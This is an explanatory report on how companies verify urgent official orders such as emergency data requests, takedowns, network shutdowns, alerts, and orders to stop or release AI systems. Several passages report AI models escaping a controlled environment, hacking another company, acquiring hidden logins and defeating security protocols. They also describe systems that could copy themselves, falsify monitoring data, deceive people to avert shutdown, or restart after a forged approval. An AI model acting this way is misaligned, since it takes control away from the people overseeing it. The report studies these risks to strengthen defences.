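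Several people may be able to stop the same system, and their powers should have different limits. A user might stop a single task, the firm running the model might stop all its copies, and the developer might stop the model on every service it controls. In Colgan's scenario the developer has no such control, so an order to the developer would achieve nothing. A government order should go to the company that can carry it out, where staff can call back to verify it, rather than into a conversation with the model.

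Instructions to release a model need more protection than instructions to stop it. A model should never restart itself or lift its own restrictions because of an approval claimed in a message. Mythos 5.1's reported susceptibility to unverifiable claims of authorisation would be especially dangerous here. If the restart command were kept in the control software and required two people, an impostor could not restart the model by persuading it.

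### How likely such forgeries are

Few formal channels exist for ordering an AI shutdown, so an impostor has little to imitate, and the danger is probably small today. It could be greater in a sudden emergency, when officials might contact companies by whatever means they could find. In 2005, authorities cut mobile service in New York's tunnels without an agreed channel for ordering it. Governments that create new powers to stop AI systems can avoid this problem by specifying in advance how recipients will authenticate an order.

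A capable AI system might also be able to cause harm more directly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill* (2026) identifies the company as Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source developers. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had gained access to outside systems during tests. Press coverage of the incidents describes hacking but doesn't describe agents posing as officials.

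The recitals of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refer to agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat developers' security protocols. Colgan and colleagues write that agents in tests have acquired and used logins their operators didn't know about. An agent with such abilities may have little need for a forged release order, because it could copy itself to another machine or falsify its monitoring data so that nobody orders a shutdown.

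Direct methods such as hacking become harder once containment works. A system on a disconnected server can't hack into another network or send an email. The risk of a false release order then comes from a copy that is still online, or from people who want the system back. Colgan and colleagues include persuasion, deception and coercion among the ways a capable system might prevent a shutdown. A human forger has fewer alternatives than a capable AI system and could exploit an emergency that somebody else had caused.

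The most serious objection is that checking orders could delay real containment. Colgan and colleagues warn that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. In such a case, a ten-minute callback could take too long. Officials could also lose too much time agreeing on the order, finding the right company and getting someone there to answer.

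A company can avoid some of that delay by acting on its own evidence. If its customer contracts allowed it, Harbour could have disconnected the 37 servers as soon as it saw the login attempts, without waiting for the agency. Automatic limits on suspicious traffic would be faster, though they would sometimes cut off an innocent customer. Neither measure needs an official order, so a forger can't trigger either with a false one. The company would still need to authenticate any later order to reconnect the servers.

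## What the cases share and where they differ

A cloud company that receives a shutdown order can check its own traffic for signs of the attack, but a phone company that receives an emergency data request usually has no evidence of the emergency except the request itself. The systems for urgent orders also differ in how much time they allow, who vouches for the sender and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

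| Order | Deadline | Who vouches for the sender | What the check covers | Known failure | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency data request | None in US law | Often nobody, sometimes a portal company | Email domain and form of the request | Forgers wrote from compromised accounts | Impossible |
| Search warrant sent to Verizon | None reported | The judge named on it | The document | Reviewers missed a private email address and a missing form | Impossible |
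| Court order or complaint to a host or search engine | Usually none | A court, or nobody | Court records or the complainant's evidence | Forged judgments, and honest complaints based on fabricated evidence | Usually possible within hours or weeks |
| European removal order | One hour | The issuing authority | Signature or secure channel, and a public register | No forgery reported, but some hosts remove first and review later | Possible for six months |
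| European emergency data order | Eight hours | National authorities, through a closed system | The sender's account and powers | No forgery reported, but many countries were not ready | Impossible |
| ICANN urgent request | 24 hours, not yet in force | Police login systems, not yet in use | The officer's status and agency | None yet | Impossible |
| US mobile shutdown order | None published | The NCC | The official's identity and the need for a shutdown | Officials cut service in 2005 without telling carriers, before the procedure existed | Service can return, but calls for help may have failed |
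| US public alert | Seconds | FEMA's platform | Digital signature and permissions | An authorised officer sent a false alert, and intruders took over station equipment | Possible, but Hawaii took 38 minutes |
| Order to stop or release an AI system | None agreed | Nobody yet | No agreed check | No forgery reported | Usually possible after a shutdown, perhaps not after a release |

### Genuine accounts and details from the sender

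Many of the failures involved a false message from a genuine source. Impostors wrote to Discord and Revolut from real official accounts. An authorised officer sent Hawaii's missile alert, and the complaints about Tor servers really came from the organisations that appeared to have sent them. Better authentication of the accounts would not have exposed any of these messages as false. Only the US mobile procedure clearly includes questions about whether the order is necessary. ICANN's rule relies on the police to attest that their own request is urgent.

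Other checks are weak because they rely on details the sender supplied. Amazon called a phone number given in a forged request, and the forger who tried to deceive PayPal included a case number for verification. AppleInsider's *Hackers posed as law enforcement to gain private Apple account data* reports that one group of forgers faked police phone numbers when calling companies' response teams. A reviewer might think such a call confirmed an email, even though both came from the forgers.

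An official form can lead a company to make the same mistake. The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation requires the certificate that carries a data order to include contact details for the issuing authority. If the certificate is forged, a company that uses those details could reach the forger. The European Commission must publish a list of the authorities each country has named, so a company can start its callback from there.

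Claiming an emergency can also remove a safeguard. When a European authority orders a foreign company to produce messages, it usually has to notify the authorities in the company's country, who can object before the company sends anything. In an emergency, the company has to send the messages within eight hours, while those authorities have 96 hours to object. Police can skip prior validation for some emergency data orders, and an authority can skip the 12-hour notice it usually gives a host before sending it a first removal order. These exceptions make sense in a kidnapping, but they also give an impostor a good reason to claim an emergency.

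Legal deadlines only partly explain why companies respond so quickly, since US law set no deadline for the request that Charter answered within minutes. Liability rules may also encourage compliance. Under the e-Evidence Regulation, companies that fail to comply with an order risk a fine. Those that obey in good faith are protected from liability for harm to users that results exclusively from obeying, although data protection duties still apply. It is unclear whether this protection would cover a company that obeyed a forgery, since a forged certificate is not an order under the regulation.

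### Why a company can't recall data

A host can usually reverse a wrongful takedown without the impostor's help, because it still has the page or can reconnect the server. To recall data it has disclosed, a company would have to get everyone with a copy to delete it, and the company can't know how many copies exist.

Under the e-Evidence Regulation, if a judge or prosecutor refuses to validate an emergency order after the company has disclosed the data, the authority that issued the order must delete the data or restrict its use. The same applies if the authorities in the company's country object after disclosure. A court can enforce this duty against a real police force, but an impostor who obtained data with a forged order has no reason to comply.

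Victims can limit some of the damage by replacing a passport or changing a phone number, but they can't change their date of birth, and moving house to escape a stalker is drastic.

Reversing a takedown also depends on the host having kept the material. The six-month preservation duty in the European Union's regulation on terrorist content doesn't cover ordinary complaints, so a host that closes an account and deletes the files may have nothing to restore. Even a restored page can come back too late, as when a news article returns the day after an election and has missed many of the readers who needed it.

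Releasing a rogue AI system or self-spreading malware is more like disclosing data than taking down a page, because copies may already exist elsewhere.

### When to verify first

The Harbour Cloud calculation assumed that a callback catches every forgery. A more general rule adds b, the share of forgeries that pass the check. As before, p is the chance that an order is forged, F is the harm of acting on a forgery, and D is the harm of delaying a genuine order. The figures here are illustrative, and F and D use the same arbitrary unit of harm.

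Harm from acting at once = pF

Harm from checking first = pbF + (1 − p)D

Checking first is better when

p(1 − b)F > (1 − p)D

Suppose 1% of orders are forged, 10% of forgeries pass the check, and acting on a forgery does 1,000 units of harm. The left side is then 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 9. If the delay does 5 units of harm, the right side is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so the company should verify first. If the delay does 20 units of harm, the right side is 19.8, so the company should act first. The choice changes when D, the harm from the delay, is about 9.1. A weaker check would prevent less harm but cause the same delay.

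F is usually smaller when the company can reverse its mistake. If F were 100 instead of 1,000, the left side would fall to 0.9, and acting first would be better even if the delay did only 1 unit of harm. This supports removing a page before checking the request, even in circumstances where a company should check first if asked for someone's home address.

Companies can also reduce D, for example by locating the requested data while they make the callback. This can make it worthwhile to check orders that they would otherwise have to obey at once.

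The rule assumes that every genuine order eventually passes. Suppose the check wrongly stops 2% of genuine orders and each refusal does 500 units of harm. This adds 0.99 × 0.02 × 500 = 9.9 to the right side, which is more than 9 even before counting any delay. A useful callback can therefore become harmful if staff refuse orders because nobody answers the phone.

The calculation can show which assumptions matter most, but it can't settle the moral question because there is no agreed unit for comparing a stranger's privacy with a kidnapped child's life. People who agree about the harms may still disagree about how often forgeries arrive, which a company can investigate.

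### Why a crisis changes the result

Suppose half of all orders are forged during a crisis, while b and F stay the same. The left side of the rule rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 450. With D at 20, the right side is 10, so the company should now check an order that it should have obeyed at once on an ordinary day.

But a crisis can also make delay more dangerous. If a genuine order would stop an attack on several hospitals, D might be 1,000, which would make the right side 500 and acting first the better choice again. Tired staff would further weaken the case for checking, because they would miss more forgeries. If they missed half, the left side would fall to 250.

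Passing the same check is also weaker evidence that an order is genuine when forgeries are common. Suppose 98% of genuine orders and 10% of forgeries pass. The illustrative figures below assume 100,000 orders in each situation.

| Result of the check | Ordinary times, 1 in 1,000 forged | Crisis, half forged |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine orders that pass | 97,902 | 49,000 |
| Forgeries that pass | 10 | 5,000 |
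| Forged share of orders that pass | About 0.01% | About 9% |
| Genuine orders that fail | 1,998 | 1,000 |
| Forgeries that fail | 90 | 45,000 |
| Forged share of orders that fail | About 4% | About 98% |

About one in 9,800 orders that pass the check is forged in ordinary times, compared with about one in 11 in the crisis, even though the staff and the procedure are the same. A company that is comfortable with one check in ordinary times may need a second one for its most dangerous orders during an emergency.

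In ordinary times, about 96% of the orders that fail the check are genuine, so an officer who fails deserves another chance. In the crisis, almost all the orders that fail are forgeries, although the 1,000 genuine ones still matter.

It is hard to estimate p from the number of failed checks. If Kodex's second verification had the illustrative error rates above, the roughly 30% failure rate that Krebs on Security (2024) reported would mean about 32% of the requests were forged. But genuine officers who didn't answer in time could produce the same failure rate. A company can learn more from callbacks when the agency expressly denies sending the request. Several denials within an hour would be a good reason to start checking everything.

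### Enrolled contacts and callbacks

Enrolling agencies' contacts in advance would have exposed the man who wrote to Verizon from a private email address. But companies have to keep their contact lists up to date, and small or foreign agencies may never enrol. The FBI advises companies to build a strong relationship with their regional FBI office, which could also give staff someone to ask about a doubtful request.

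Enrolment does not stop an impostor who takes over an enrolled account. TechSpot reported a forger's claim that his group had sent requests through Kodex from compromised police accounts until Kodex locked the group out. In *Cyber Intel Brief*, Miller-Osborn (2026) found that a seller was still offering access to police accounts and to a request portal. Companies should not treat an enrolled account as sufficient evidence that a dangerous order is genuine.

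A callback is the best single check against the documented police forgeries, because it can work even when the impostor controls the official's email. It would not have exposed the false complaints about Tor servers or the court orders that plaintiffs obtained by deceiving a judge.

Calling the officer to confirm a request can fail if the officer is dishonest. According to AppleInsider, one group of forgers sometimes worked with police officers who let it use their email accounts for a share of the profit. Such an officer would confirm the false request. Calling a supervisor or the duty desk is safer, provided the person who answers knows about the emergency and not just the officer's name.

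A callback mostly takes up staff time and delays the response. Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence Day One Is Approaching* points out that a company with eight hours to answer a European order must confirm that it is authentic, find the right data and check for legal conflicts. By August 2026 every EU country was relying on the same software for these orders. A fault in that software could force many authorities to use other channels at once, and companies would then need to make more callbacks.

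### Approval by several people

NIST's security guidance includes a control that requires two authorised people to approve certain commands. According to the current text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, organisations should consider rotating this duty to make collusion less likely. They should also consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response.

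The earlier wording in Tenable's *AC 3(2)* did not require two approvals in emergencies. The current wording suits emergency orders better, because a blanket exception would let an impostor avoid the second approver by claiming an emergency.

A second approver would very likely have stopped Hawaii's false alert, because everyone else in the room had heard that it was an exercise. The FCC later recommended that more than one person confirm the wording of a public alert, according to KALW (2018).

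A second reviewer would have helped Discord much less if both reviewers had looked only at the same email from a genuine account. Two checks that each pass 10% of forgeries would together pass 1% if their mistakes were independent, but might pass close to 10% if both relied on the same evidence. One reviewer should therefore make the callback or examine the company's own records.

Requiring two independent checks also means rejecting more genuine orders. If each check passes 98% of them, the two together pass about 96%. The company also needs two people on duty or on call, which is a considerable burden for a small host. It could require the second approval only for orders that it can't reverse or that would affect many people.

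### Limited first steps and automatic expiry

A company that receives a European data order must first preserve the data. This keeps the evidence from disappearing while staff check the sender, and an impostor gains nothing from a copy the company keeps to itself. But a preserved copy doesn't help the police find a missing child that night, so the company still has to finish its check quickly.

Some first steps are themselves harmful. A person whose bank account is frozen may be unable to pay rent. An impostor may also use a false freeze order to win trust, so a company should check any later request for the money as thoroughly as it would a first request from an unknown sender.

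Other orders would not work in a weaker form. If a phone might trigger a bomb in a tunnel, weakening the signal is not enough. But companies can often limit the shutdown to a smaller area, such as one tunnel instead of a whole city.

Automatic expiry limits how long a forged order can do harm. A European preservation order lapses after 60 days, or 90 if the authority extends it, unless the authority confirms that it has requested the data. A forged order to shut down a mobile network could expire after a few hours if nobody renewed it through an authenticated channel. Expiry doesn't protect against a false data request, because it can't undo a disclosure.

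An expiry date can also be dangerous, since the end of a measure has the same effect as a release order. A quarantine on a rogue AI system should not end because the official who was meant to renew it couldn't get through, so its expiry date should prompt a review while the machines stay disconnected. Renewals also create work for the authority during a crisis and give impostors another message to forge.

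Agencies can apply time limits to accounts too. The FBI recommends that organisations automatically disable administrator accounts when nobody needs them. A police force could similarly turn off each officer's permission to send emergency orders outside their shift, which would give impostors fewer hours to use a stolen account. However, an officer called in unexpectedly might have to wait for access.

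### Separate checks for release

Harbour Cloud's procedure required a second official's confirmation only before a release. This safeguard slows genuine releases. If a mobile shutdown has left a whole city without service, waiting for the second official could itself lead to deaths.

A second official's agreement adds little if both officials rely on the same false report that the danger has passed. One of them should have independent evidence, such as an engineer's examination of the machines.

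### Logs and drills

A log of requests grouped by sender might have exposed the Revolut fraud early. But logs help only if someone reviews them in time. They also contain sensitive information about people under investigation, so anyone who stole a response team's log might learn whom the police suspect.

Since August 2026, EU countries have had to count the emergency data orders that failed to get validation afterwards. This will show how often real authorities issue orders that a judge or prosecutor then rejects. It won't count forgeries sent by outsiders who never ask for validation. Companies may publish their own figures but don't have to, and forgeries are not among the items the regulation suggests they include.

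Drills can show whether staff follow a procedure under pressure, but a badly run drill can itself cause an emergency. According to Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018), Hawaii's agency held six missile drills in the eight days before the test that produced the false alert. The FCC found this rate far above normal and concluded that frequent tests with poor safeguards had made a false alert more likely. Other agencies told the FCC they would not tolerate a drill without proper supervision.

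The FCC recommended holding internal tests in a closed environment, where a mistake can't reach the public. Hawaii's agency began requiring a supervisor at every drill and suspended its missile drills, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. The suspension removed the immediate danger, but staff who stop practising may respond slowly in a real emergency.

A company could test its response team with a mix of harmless forgeries and realistic imitations of genuine orders, counting how often staff accept the former or refuse the latter. Testing only forgeries would reward staff for refusing everything. The test should use invented customers so that a mistake exposes nobody's data.

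These drills would give the company its own rough estimate of b. If staff accepted three of 30 test forgeries, the measured rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. The company would need hundreds of tests for a precise figure, and each one takes reviewers away from real requests. A small drill could still show whether staff looked up the agency's number themselves or called the one in the message.
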